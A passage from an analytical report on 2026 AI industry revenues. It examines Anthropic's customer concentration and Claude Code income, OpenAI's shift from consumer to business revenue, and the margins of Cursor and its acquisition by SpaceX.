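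Spending is concentrated among the large customers too. More than 1,900 of them paid over $1 million, and about 250 paid over $10 million. The five largest accounted for $8.3 billion, or about 25% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

Sacra notes that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue in the third quarter, leaving 21% for the top five. If these were the same five companies, their share in the first half must have been about 29%. Anthropic's dependence on them seems to be falling quickly, but only because other customers' spending grew faster, as the five also spent more per quarter than before.

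Anthropic doesn't seem to count the cloud providers as customers here. About 48% of first-half revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so at least one of them must have handled 16% or more. Since no customer exceeded 10%, Anthropic must be counting the organizations that use Claude. This fits its gross reporting, which treats those organizations as the buyers.

About half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, these companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic, Fried writes. At that rate, a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual expenses, including $4 billion in payroll, would pay Anthropic less than $20 million a year, or under 0.5% of its payroll. Some of these companies may have handed whole projects to agents, but as a group they haven't moved a noticeable part of their payroll to Claude. The technology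 analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, thinks it is still very early and points out that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software.

Customers that build products on Claude can also become competitors. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered that market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic loses API revenue in such cases but may gain revenue from its own product, so its revenue mix by product can change even if lawyers use AI as much as before.

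### Net revenue retention of 900%

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September 2026. This means the customers it had a year earlier were bringing in about nine times as much revenue, counting those who had left as zero and excluding new customers. A software company would normally be pleased with 120%.

In a hypothetical case that produces the same figure, three customers spent $100,000, $50,000 and $50,000 last year. This year the first spends $1.6 million, the second spends $200,000 and the third has left. Revenue from the group has risen from $200,000 to $1.8 million, a retention rate of 900%, although only the first customer's spending grew more than ninefold.

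Anthropic leaves the Pro and Max plans out of the calculation because, it says, a fixed price can't show customers expanding or cutting back. This makes the retention figure higher than it would be for the whole business, but it still helps show where the growth came from. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, and nine times that is $12.4 billion, or 73% of revenue a year later. Leaving all subscriptions out of the starting figure, using their 17% share for 2025, lowers the result to about 61%. So if the retention figure holds for quarterly revenue, between 60% and 75% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from organizations that were already paying a year before.

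This weakens Randaly's objection about slow sales to businesses, since most of Anthropic's growth apparently didn't require new customers. An employer with 1,000 fixed-price seats would have to buy 8,000 more to spend nine times as much. If it pays by the token, its engineers can increase spending that much by giving agents longer jobs.

However, retention can rise either because agents do longer jobs or because more people have access to them. A company that tried Claude with 20 engineers in 2025 and gave it to 180 in 2026 would also have a retention of 900%, even if each engineer used it only as much as before. Only growth in use per engineer would suggest that agents were taking on more of the work.

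### Claude Code and the missing total for coding

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025. Its run rate passed $1 billion that November and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a post on the investor blog inter.capital. Futurum Group reports the same figure for February. Claude Code accounted for 18% of Anthropic's total run rate that month, which was $14 billion. In November the share was at least 11%, because Anthropic's total run rate was below the $9 billion it reached at the end of the year.

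The share may have changed a lot since then, as the company's revenue has grown several times over. Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for the company would put Claude Code's run rate in October 2026 at about $14 billion if its share were still 18%, and at $24 billion if it were 30%. The revenue note in the filing doesn't show Claude Code's share, because it lists only consumption and subscription revenue, with no total for Claude Code or for coding.

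Even an up-to-date figure for Claude Code would leave out coding customers do in the ordinary chatbot, in other companies' tools and with internal agents they have built on the API.

There is a smaller error in the other direction, since people also use Claude Code for documentation and data analysis. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's showcase example is a drive by the Mars rover Perseverance, for which NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan the route and write the navigation commands. That work could be classed as either coding or route planning. Anthropic must also decide how much of a Max subscriber's fee to attribute to Claude Code, since the same fee pays for the chatbot. These decisions could change the product's reported revenue considerably even if customers did nothing differently.

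Claude's share of companies' coding workloads is sometimes used in place of the missing total. inter.capital cites surveys that put this share at 42% to 54%, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. The share would be the same whether coding made up a tenth of Anthropic's revenue or nearly all of it.

Anthropic's Economic Index reports classify samples of Claude use by the occupational task each one resembles. In the September 2025 edition, computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, made up 44% of use on Anthropic's API and 36% of use in the Claude app. If coding's share of revenue matched its share of use, with the API figure applied to all revenue from metered usage and the app figure to all subscription revenue, coding would bring in about 42% of the total.

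That estimate is crude because the sample predates most of Anthropic's growth, excludes sales through cloud providers, and counts uses rather than dollars. An agent working through a large codebase uses far more tokens than a request to translate a paragraph, so coding's share of revenue is probably higher than its share of uses. A share above half seems quite plausible to me, but this is a guess that the accounts neither support nor rule out.

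### What heavy Claude Code users spend

The filing contains one direct comparison between coding and other work, for users on the Claude Enterprise plan in the third quarter of 2026. Those who didn't use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, which is up to $1,500 a month or $18,000 a year.

This comparison sets the heaviest users of one product against the average user of the others. The introduction to GeekPark's article leaves out the 5% and shortens the comparison to the claim that enterprise users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as ordinary users. The $75 group, which Rijo calls "non-coding", may include people who write code in the chatbot.

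The average Claude Code user could spend much less than the heaviest ones. Suppose that, of 100 Claude Code users, the five heaviest each spend 20 times as much as the average user without Claude Code. Those five together spend as much as 100 users without it. If the other 95 spent nothing, the average Claude Code user would spend the same as the average user without Claude Code. If the 95 spent nearly as much as the top five, the average would be close to 20 times as high. The filing's comparison is not enough to determine where the true ratio lies between 1 and 20.

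The comparison does show that a small group of people can use a great deal of metered AI. A company would pay up to $18 million a year for 1,000 heavy users, compared with less than $900,000 for 1,000 of the others.

The $1,500 is also far below the prices FutureSearch used for its agents. It is 15% of the $10,000 a month OpenAI had reportedly considered for a software development agent, and less than the $2,000 for a simpler one. A heavy user's employer still pays the programmer's salary too. The bill looks more like the price of an expensive tool for an engineer than the price of a replacement, although a company could have cut its engineering staff and given the remaining engineers more agents to manage.

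Office users also add to metered revenue. On the self-service Enterprise plan, a $75 monthly bill would be $20 in subscription revenue and $55 in consumption revenue. The 79% of revenue from consumption is therefore a poor estimate of the share from coding.

Judging by the same prices, the five largest customers are more likely to be companies that build their own products on Claude, or technology companies with very large engineering departments, than ordinary employers that have given Claude to their office staff. At $75 a month, a customer would need about 2.5 million users to spend $1.7 billion in nine months, and hardly any company employs that many people. At $1,500 a month, it would need about 123,000 heavy Claude Code users.

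### Slower growth in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the $600 million in price cuts between the second and third quarters came from lower prices on new model versions and from contractual discounts.

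Price cuts explain little of the fall in the growth rate. Adding back the $600 million they cost would raise third-quarter revenue to $17.6 billion and growth to 52%. Most of the fall comes from the larger starting point. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, and the same increase in the third would have meant growth of only 59%. The actual increase was $5.4 billion, $1.4 billion less. The price cuts account for $0.6 billion of that shortfall, leaving $0.8 billion unexplained. This assumes that customers would have used just as much at the old prices. If the cuts encouraged more use, they reduced revenue by less than $600 million and the unexplained part is larger.

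The price cuts are relevant to whether Anthropic can price agents by the wages they save. Rijo quotes the company's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor, Opus 5. A customer running the same tasks would spend about 40% less, and Anthropic would need about 67% more tasks to earn the same revenue. A seller that could charge by the value of the work would have kept more of that saving. Passing it on makes sense if customers can easily switch to a rival, as FutureSearch expected they could with the API.

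Anthropic's costs fit this explanation less well. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so for more than a year it kept a growing share of what customers paid. The figure then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Anthropic blames the lower margin mainly on $5 billion of computing that it had to rent at short notice and high prices. The ratio also includes computing used for research and other purposes besides serving customers, so it doesn't measure the profit margin on agents.

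A shortage of computing capacity might have held back revenue as well as raising costs. Anthropic states in the filing that customer demand has exceeded its available capacity. If the shortage did limit sales, some of the slowdown would reflect limited supply rather than weaker demand from employers.

Mowshowitz puts more weight on competition. He thinks Anthropic had a bad period when users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra model. He also mentions data retention issues with Fable, another Claude model, and claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter. If he is right about Astra, part of the missing revenue went to OpenAI, and spending on coding agents across the industry slowed less than it appears from Anthropic's accounts.

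Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Sacra's estimates don't show that yet. The estimated run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, an increase of 23% in three months.

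## OpenAI: from ChatGPT subscriptions to an even split with business customers

OpenAI's revenue came mainly from individuals paying a fixed monthly fee for ChatGPT until 2026, when revenue from business customers caught up. OpenAI's executives divide revenue by buyer, into consumer and business, while Anthropic's accounts divide it by pricing, so OpenAI's business share is not directly comparable with the 79% of Anthropic's revenue that comes from consumption-based pricing.

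### Subscriptions in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, according to FutureSearch. In the middle of that year, its annual run rate was $3.4 billion, with about 85% from subscriptions and 15% from the API. The 85% seems to include company seats, so the share from individuals was lower. In June 2024, 7.7 million individuals paid for ChatGPT. At $20 a month each, they would have brought in $1.85 billion a year, or 54% of the run rate. That leaves about $1 billion of subscription revenue for 1.2 million company seats, or $72 per seat per month. This seems high, so individuals probably supplied somewhat more than 54%.

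The API's 15% understates how much companies used OpenAI's models. Much of the API traffic went through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and FutureSearch thought Microsoft might keep up to 80% of what those customers paid.

Company seats grew from 150,000 in January 2024 to more than 2 million in February 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI hits 3 million business subscribers* reports 3 million by June 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was $10 billion. Assuming a price of $30 a month per seat, they brought in about $1.1 billion a year, or 11% of the total. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that growth among individual users had fuelled adoption by companies. Anthropic describes the same pattern.

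OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that "we entered the year at 60-40," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. She presumably meant that 60% came from consumers, which would be about $12 billion a year, and 40% from businesses, about $8 billion.

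### Working backward from the third quarter of 2026

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50%, from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). On November 10, Friar told Yahoo Finance that business revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue had risen 20%, and each now supplied about half of the total (孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) gives the same figures, and GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) puts the split at nearly 50–50.

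Friar gave round numbers, and OpenAI publishes no accounts to compare them with, but they are consistent with each other. If business and consumer revenue were each $5 billion in the third quarter, then second-quarter revenue was $2.5 billion from business and about $4.2 billion from consumers. The sum, $6.7 billion, matches the reported total.

The check also works without assuming an even split. If b is business revenue in the second quarter, in billions of dollars, then

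2b + 1.2(6.7 − b) = 10,

which gives b = 2.45. Business revenue in the third quarter would then be $4.9 billion, or 49% of the total. The growth rates and the two quarterly totals therefore imply the even split that Friar described.

| Period | Total ($ billion) | Consumer share | Business share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3.4 (run rate) | about 54% or more | about 46% or less | Estimate from subscriber numbers |
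| Start of 2026 | about 20 (run rate) | 60% | 40% | Friar |
| April to June 2026 | 6.7 (revenue) | 63% | 37% | Calculated from Friar's growth rates |
| July to September 2026 | 10.0 (revenue) | about 50% | about 50% | Friar |

Business customers supplied about $2.5 billion, or three quarters, of the $3.3 billion increase. Their 37% share in the second quarter is sensitive to rounding. It would have been 32% if consumer revenue had grown by 25%, and 40% if it had grown by 15%.

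It is not entirely clear what doubled. Neely (2026), in *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, writes that OpenAI's enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter, which would mean from the end of June to the end of September. OpenAI's total run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September. If businesses and consumers each accounted for half of that, the same growth rates would put the total at $33.3 billion at the end of June.

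However, 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026) reports that an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg put growth in July alone at more than 20%. July's run rate would then have been at least $40 billion, or $3.3 billion for the month. September revenue was about $4.2 billion, so even if August only matched July, the quarter's total would have been about $10.8 billion. The reported $10 billion fits better if Friar was comparing whole quarters.

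In August, Friar told shareholders that business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, although she had expected the two to be level only by the end of 2026. Her statement is harder to reconcile with an even split over the whole third quarter. If business supplied half of that quarter's revenue and kept growing faster than consumer revenue, its share must have been below half in July and above half in September. Business would then have overtaken consumer revenue around August, so her statement may have been only slightly early. She may also have counted signed contracts or used some other definition of business revenue.

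The business share also seems to have fallen before it rose sharply. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, so it was about $5.7 billion in the first. If businesses provided 40% of first-quarter revenue, their spending rose only about 8% in the second quarter, while consumer revenue rose about 25%. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the same three months, so OpenAI may have been losing the competition for companies' new spending. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, admitted to staff in July that the company had been trying to catch up with Anthropic.

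OpenAI's business revenue rose by $2.5 billion in the third quarter, while Anthropic's growth slowed. OpenAI's gain was about three times the $0.8 billion of Anthropic's slowdown that price cuts didn't explain. It was therefore large enough for Mowshowitz's view that OpenAI's Astra model won business from Anthropic to be plausible, although many customers may have increased their spending with both companies.

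### The consumer half

ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users in the third quarter, about 22 million more than a quarter earlier, according to 孙. Friar put the number above 100 million. Both figures are already well above the 62 million subscribers in FutureSearch's median forecast for mid-2027. ChatGPT also gained about 200 million free users in the quarter, and about 1.2 billion people now use it each week, of whom roughly 8.5% pay.

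OpenAI doesn't publish its revenue per subscriber, but a rough estimate for the quarter is about $18 a month. This assumes that the number of paying users rose steadily from 78 million to 100 million, for an average of 89 million. Advertising probably brought in about $0.25 billion of the $5 billion in consumer revenue, which leaves about $4.75 billion from subscriptions over the three months.

That estimate assumes that advertising counts as consumer revenue and that all paying users are individuals. If 10 million of them had company seats, which OpenAI would count as business revenue, the average for the others would be $20. If most of the new subscribers joined early in the quarter, the average would be closer to $16.

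An average near the $20 price of the Plus plan could come from a mix of higher and lower payments. For example, if 3% of subscribers paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, the rest would need to average only about $12, through discounts and cheaper plans, to produce that average. Those 2.7 million Pro subscribers would pay about $6.4 billion a year. FutureSearch treats the assistants in the Pro plan as agents, so it might have put much of that money in its agent row.

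The number of paying users grew by about 28% during the quarter, while consumer revenue grew by 20%. New subscribers may have chosen cheaper plans. Timing also explains part of the gap, because someone who subscribed in September counted as a full user but paid for only one month of the quarter.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, when the ad business reached a run rate of $1 billion. That is about 2% of OpenAI's total run rate a month later ($50 billion), and less than a dollar a year for each of the 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT every week without paying. A subscriber at $18 a month brings in more than 200 times as much. Even if ad revenue grew tenfold, it would be only about half of subscription revenue.

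### The business half

OpenAI's business revenue comes from company seats, the API and agents that companies pay for by use or under larger contracts. 孙 notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much each product or customer group contributed to the growth. When it announced a new chief revenue officer in August, OpenAI (2026) said its products reached more than two million businesses. With $5 billion in quarterly revenue, that averages about $10,000 a year per business. The typical customer probably pays much less, as at Anthropic, where a small number of large customers account for most of the revenue.

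Ordinary seats can't easily explain a doubling in one quarter. An extra $2.5 billion per quarter is $833 million a month. At $30 a month per seat, OpenAI would have needed about 28 million more paid seats than in the previous quarter, but by June 2025 it had sold only 3 million business seats in total. Even at $100 a seat, it would have needed more than 8 million. At $1,500 a month, roughly what the heaviest Claude Code users on company plans spend, about 560,000 people would have been enough. Most of the increase therefore probably came from metered use, large contracts or products that cost far more than a chatbot seat.

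孙 relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that demand for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's image models raised API sales, which is some direct evidence for metered use.

If OpenAI reported its partner sales gross, as Anthropic does, and all those sales were to businesses, businesses would account for nearly two thirds of its September run rate.

The Microsoft agreement may also have limited OpenAI's sales. Friar said the Azure contract had held the company back and that Anthropic had shown her how powerful selling through several cloud providers could be (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). She expects agreements with more providers to help growth considerably in 2027. OpenAI will keep Azure as its main cloud partner, according to GameBusiness.jp. If Friar is right, the business share could rise in 2027 because more companies can buy OpenAI's models through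 their existing cloud provider, even if the models do no more of those companies' work than before.

### Codex inside ChatGPT plans

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is the product most relevant to the short-timeline scenarios, but OpenAI's revenue figures don't show how much Codex earns. Individuals also use Codex on personal ChatGPT plans, so the $5 billion of business revenue is not an upper limit on Codex revenue.

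Separating Codex revenue from the rest of ChatGPT subscription revenue requires a rule for dividing the fee. In a hypothetical example, a subscriber pays $20 a month, asks the chatbot 90 questions and gives Codex 10 jobs, each of which uses 100 times as much computing as a question. Codex's share of the fee would be $2 if it were divided by number of requests and about $18 if it were divided by computing used.

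| Rule for dividing the $20 fee | Codex revenue per month |
|---|---|
| By number of requests | $2.00 |
| By computing used | $18.35 |
| The whole fee, if the person subscribed for Codex | $20.00 |
| Nothing, if the person would have subscribed anyway | $0 |

With 10 million such subscribers, Codex would earn $240 million a year under the first rule and $2.2 billion under the second, from the same customers making the same payments. Comparing a published Codex figure with Claude Code's run rate would require knowing which rule OpenAI used, and Claude Code's run rate has the same problem with Max plans. A count of Codex users wouldn't show how much revenue to credit to Codex either, since some might try it once a month while others keep several agents working all day.

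Product boundaries are also becoming less clear. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, inside the same application, and in November 2026 it planned to merge the Chat and Work modes so users wouldn't have to switch between them, according to Sacra. A request that starts as a question and ends with an agent editing a spreadsheet would then be hard to assign to one product in a breakdown.

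### What OpenAI credits for the growth

OpenAI's explanations changed somewhat over the year, but most included coding. At the July staff meeting, Friar and Taylor credited the GPT-5.6 models, ChatGPT Work and Codex. Quartz quotes a report that annualized recurring revenue in July had "already exceeded the total for the second quarter". Friar probably meant that OpenAI had added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter. The literal reading would be trivial, since a year's revenue at the current rate is nearly always more than a past quarter's.

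In August, 凤凰网 relayed a Bloomberg report that named coding tools, subscriptions and the new advertising business as sources of growth. According to the memo Bloomberg obtained, business revenue grew 32% in July, compared with just over 20% for the whole company. By November, Friar was listing the business products as coding, cybersecurity and Dots, OpenAI's agents for companies. She also said that sales to small and medium-sized businesses were growing unusually fast, although accounts of the interview differ on how fast. 杨 writes that growth in the third quarter exceeded the previous six quarters' growth combined, while 东方财富网 writes only that it was faster than in the past six quarters.

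Executives made these statements to employees, shareholders and investors while the company was raising money, which gave them reason to emphasize new products with a large potential market. None of the statements included revenue by product. They are still reasonable evidence that coding contributed a lot to the growth, because OpenAI named it repeatedly and Anthropic was growing in the same market. But they are weak evidence of which products contributed most, since Friar could truthfully have credited Dots even if it brought in a small fraction of what Codex did.

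The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, also credits "aggressive price cuts". If OpenAI's average price for a given amount of work had fallen by 30%, for instance, business customers would have had to buy almost three times as much work for revenue from them to double.

Customers were asking for lower costs. Friar told shareholders in August that companies had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, to looking at what they got for their money. She said OpenAI's newest model was 54% more efficient on coding tasks done by agents. If that means the same job needs 54% fewer tokens at the same price per token, a customer would have to run more than twice as many jobs to spend as much as before. Like Anthropic's price cuts, this counts against the idea that agents' prices follow wages.

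### A flat run rate in the autumn

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). This was nearly 20% below its internal projections, which must have been around $62 billion. It would have to grow 40% in December to reach the $70 billion it had reportedly expected by the end of the year.

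The next quarterly figures may not show that OpenAI's run rate has stopped rising. At a constant run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. All of that growth would come from the rise in the run rate during the summer.

The figures don't show which half of OpenAI's revenue stalled. If consumer and business revenue each had a run rate of $25 billion at the end of September, and consumer revenue kept growing at 20% a quarter, consumer revenue would have reached about $28 billion by the end of November. Business revenue would then have fallen by roughly an eighth, to about $22 billion. It seems more likely that growth slowed in both, but even zero growth in business revenue would be a sharp change after it had just doubled in a quarter.

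The weak reception of GPT-6.2 was the main cause, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). This can explain only part of the two months, since GPT-6.2 came out in November. OpenAI's own cheaper models might be another cause. On September 30, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which 孙 reports matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of complex software engineering at about a fifth of the cost per task. A customer that moved its coding work from Astra to Sol would have to run about five times as many tasks to spend the same amount, so revenue could stay flat while agents did much more work.

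OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. Advertising is too small to make up much of the shortfall of about $12 billion, since doubling it from its August level would add $1 billion a year. Cybersecurity could add more, because companies may pay a lot for it, but OpenAI gave no figure.

In early December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's main goal was now "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. The number of weekly ChatGPT users would no longer be the main measure of success, Neely writes, citing Bloomberg. Brockman said OpenAI would keep the free and cheap plans but would sometimes build new capabilities first for people and companies able to pay for them. More than nine in ten weekly users pay nothing, so this policy would mostly favor businesses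 and subscribers on the expensive plans.

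## Cursor and GitHub Copilot: coding tools built on other companies' models

Employers also buy coding agents from companies that get most of their models from other developers. The best-known of these tools are Cursor, a code editor made by the startup Anysphere until SpaceX bought it in August 2026, and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. Part of what an employer pays for them goes to Anthropic, OpenAI or another model developer, which books it as API revenue.

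### How a coding-tool company earns and spends

When a programmer asks Cursor to fix a bug, Cursor's software gathers the relevant files, sends them to a model, applies the model's changes and runs the tests. If a test fails, it calls the model again. The programmer's employer pays Cursor a fixed fee per seat, a fee for usage, or both. Cursor pays the model developer for the tokens in every call. These payments are API revenue for the model developer and one of Cursor's largest costs.

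A tool company that charges a fixed fee loses money on any customer whose use costs more in model fees than the customer pays. In a hypothetical example, programmers each pay $20 a month. A light user costs the company $5 a month in model fees, and a heavy user costs it $150.

| Monthly figures | 5 heavy users | 15 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Tool company's revenue | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Model developer's API revenue | $1,225 | $2,675 |
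| Tool company's gross margin | 39% | −34% |

When ten more customers become heavy users, the model developer's API revenue more than doubles, although customers pay no more than before. The tool company's investors make up the difference.

The startup newsletter Newcomer reported that Cursor had negative gross margins in 2025, mainly because some individual subscribers ran up huge computing bills that Cursor had to pay to Anthropic. Contracts with companies had far better margins because they combined seat fees with usage charges.

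Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* cites an estimate by the investment firm Foundamental that Cursor's gross margin was −30% in mid-2025, and puts Cursor's payments to Anthropic at $650 million when its run rate was $500 million. The two figures are probably not independent, because a company with $500 million in revenue and a margin of −30% has costs of exactly $650 million. The payment figure therefore seems to count all of Cursor's costs as payments to Anthropic, although Cursor also offered models from OpenAI and Google. If the margin is right, customers covered only 77% of the costs and investors paid the rest, so some of the API revenue that model developers earned from Cursor was not evidence of what employers would pay for coding agents.

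Cursor may have spent even more on models than its gross margin implies. Palazzolo and Weinberg write in The Information that some startups, including Cursor, book part of their model spending as marketing. This raises the gross margin but leaves the total loss unchanged.

Cursor also competes with its main supplier, Anthropic. A subscriber to Anthropic's $200-a-month Claude Code plan may use up to $5,000 of compute a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. If Cursor had to pay a supplier $5,000 for the same work and charged the subscriber $200, it would lose $4,800 a month on that subscriber. Anthropic can more easily afford a few such subscribers because it pays only for the computing and many others on the plan use much less.

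### Cursor's run rate and its payments to Anthropic

Cursor's run rate grew about 70-fold in less than two years. The early figures come from Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Two of the later ones come from Amplifying, which tracks coding tools and takes its June figure from Forbes. The last comes from 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), which cites SpaceX's accounts for the $608 million that Cursor brought in between August 14 and the end of September. Over those 48 days, Cursor earned revenue at a rate of about $4.6 billion a year.

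| Date | Cursor's run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million | Sacra |
| April 2025 | $200 million | Sacra |
| Mid-2025 | $500 million | Tech Trenches |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | The Information |
| February 2026 | about $2 billion | Amplifying |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7 billion | The Information |
| June 2026 | about $4 billion | Amplifying |
| August 14 to September 30, 2026 | about $4.6 billion | Calculated from 凤凰网 |

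Cursor's run rate quadrupled in the seven months to June and then rose only about 15% by late summer. Sacra reports that before the sale, the company had forecast more than $6 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching that would require the run rate to grow another 30% in roughly the last three months of the year. Large companies supply about 60% of the revenue. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* puts annualized business revenue at about $2.6 billion in June, which would be 65% of Amplifying's total for that month.

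Cursor was probably one of Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025. QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the draft of Anthropic's filing showed two unnamed customers that each supplied 12% of that year's revenue, or about $550 million. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In August 2025, VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* had already attributed about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion run rate to the two tools combined.

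The guess about Cursor is consistent with the company's revenue. If its run rate grew smoothly between the dates in the table, Cursor took in about $540 million in 2025. At gross margins between −23% and −30%, its cost of revenue was about $660 million to $700 million. A payment of $550 million to Anthropic would be roughly four fifths of that, which is high but not implausible for a tool so dependent on Claude.

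By 2026, Cursor could no longer have been that important to Anthropic. The same method gives Cursor revenue of about $2.5 billion for the first nine months of the year, less than 8% of Anthropic's $33.2 billion. Even if Cursor had spent all of it on Claude, its share of Anthropic's revenue would have fallen by about a third. Cursor was still growing quickly, but Anthropic grew faster by selling Claude Code and other products directly.

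### Composer and the open-weight alternative

By mid-2025, Cursor was already rushing to reduce its reliance on Anthropic's models to improve its margins, according to The Information. It developed its own family of coding models, Composer. According to Synopticon Research's *AI Market Intelligence* (2026), Cursor released Composer 2 on March 19, 2026 without naming the model it had started from. Within a day, a developer found an identifier in Cursor's API responses that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, as Cursor did. By May, Cursor was attributing more than 85% of Composer 2.5 to its own work, according to Amplifying.

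Cursor priced the default version of Composer 2 at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Sonnet. A coding job that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $7.50 with Sonnet and $3.75 with Composer. If a customer switches the job to Composer, Anthropic loses $7.50. Cursor keeps the $3.75, minus the cost of running the model, instead of passing nearly all the revenue on to Anthropic. Moonshot might get nothing, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers generally doesn't pay the model's developer by the token.

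Tech Trenches objects that this only shifts Cursor's spending from Anthropic to its own computers. That is true of the computing cost, but an API price normally also includes the seller's margin and some of its research costs. Cursor avoids paying those, though it has to pay for its own training.

Cursor's margins improved around the same time, from −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026 to slightly positive by April. Sacra attributes the improvement to Composer and to sending requests to cheaper models. Cursor still lost money on individual accounts.

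Cursor's margins could have improved without it buying less from other companies. Its costs fell from $1.23 to just under $1.00 per dollar of revenue, but its revenue more than doubled between that winter quarter and April, so its total costs roughly doubled. Outside suppliers would have earned less from Cursor only if about half of those costs had moved to Cursor's own models. Composer may therefore have slowed the growth of Anthropic's sales to Cursor without reducing them.

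Composer also supports part of FutureSearch's case against the API business. Cursor moved some of its work to Composer, which was built on a freely downloadable model, and charged half as much for it. But Anthropic's metered revenue grew enormously in the same months, so losing some of a large customer's work did little damage to its total sales.

### The sale to SpaceX

In April 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It exercised the option in June and completed the purchase on August 14. Cursor told its users that SpaceX's computers would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceX made it the default model in its coding agent, Grok Build.

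The purchase changes how a switch away from Claude shows up in revenue figures. When a programmer uses Claude inside Cursor, SpaceX books the customer's payment and Anthropic books API revenue. If the programmer switches to Grok, SpaceX books the same payment, but no one books API revenue because Grok is SpaceX's own model. Total API revenue can therefore fall while employers spend as much on coding agents as before.

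Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed to shut off access on November 12. It said that Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI later extended access without announcing a new end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

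OpenAI probably wouldn't lose much revenue by leaving Cursor. If a quarter of Cursor's revenue went to OpenAI, that would be about $1.2 billion a year, or a little over 2% of OpenAI's run rate. Some programmers would also switch to Codex to keep using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would then receive their whole payment instead of only the part Cursor passed on.

SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The new name covers both the editor and SpaceX's older command-line tool. Customers can still choose Anthropic, Google and open-weight models, so the renaming alone takes no API revenue from the suppliers. They could lose some if SpaceX makes Grok the default or the cheapest choice in the editor too. SpaceX is also trying to win customers from the suppliers' own products by letting users of the command-line tool import their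 Claude Code settings and continue conversations they began in Claude Code or Codex.

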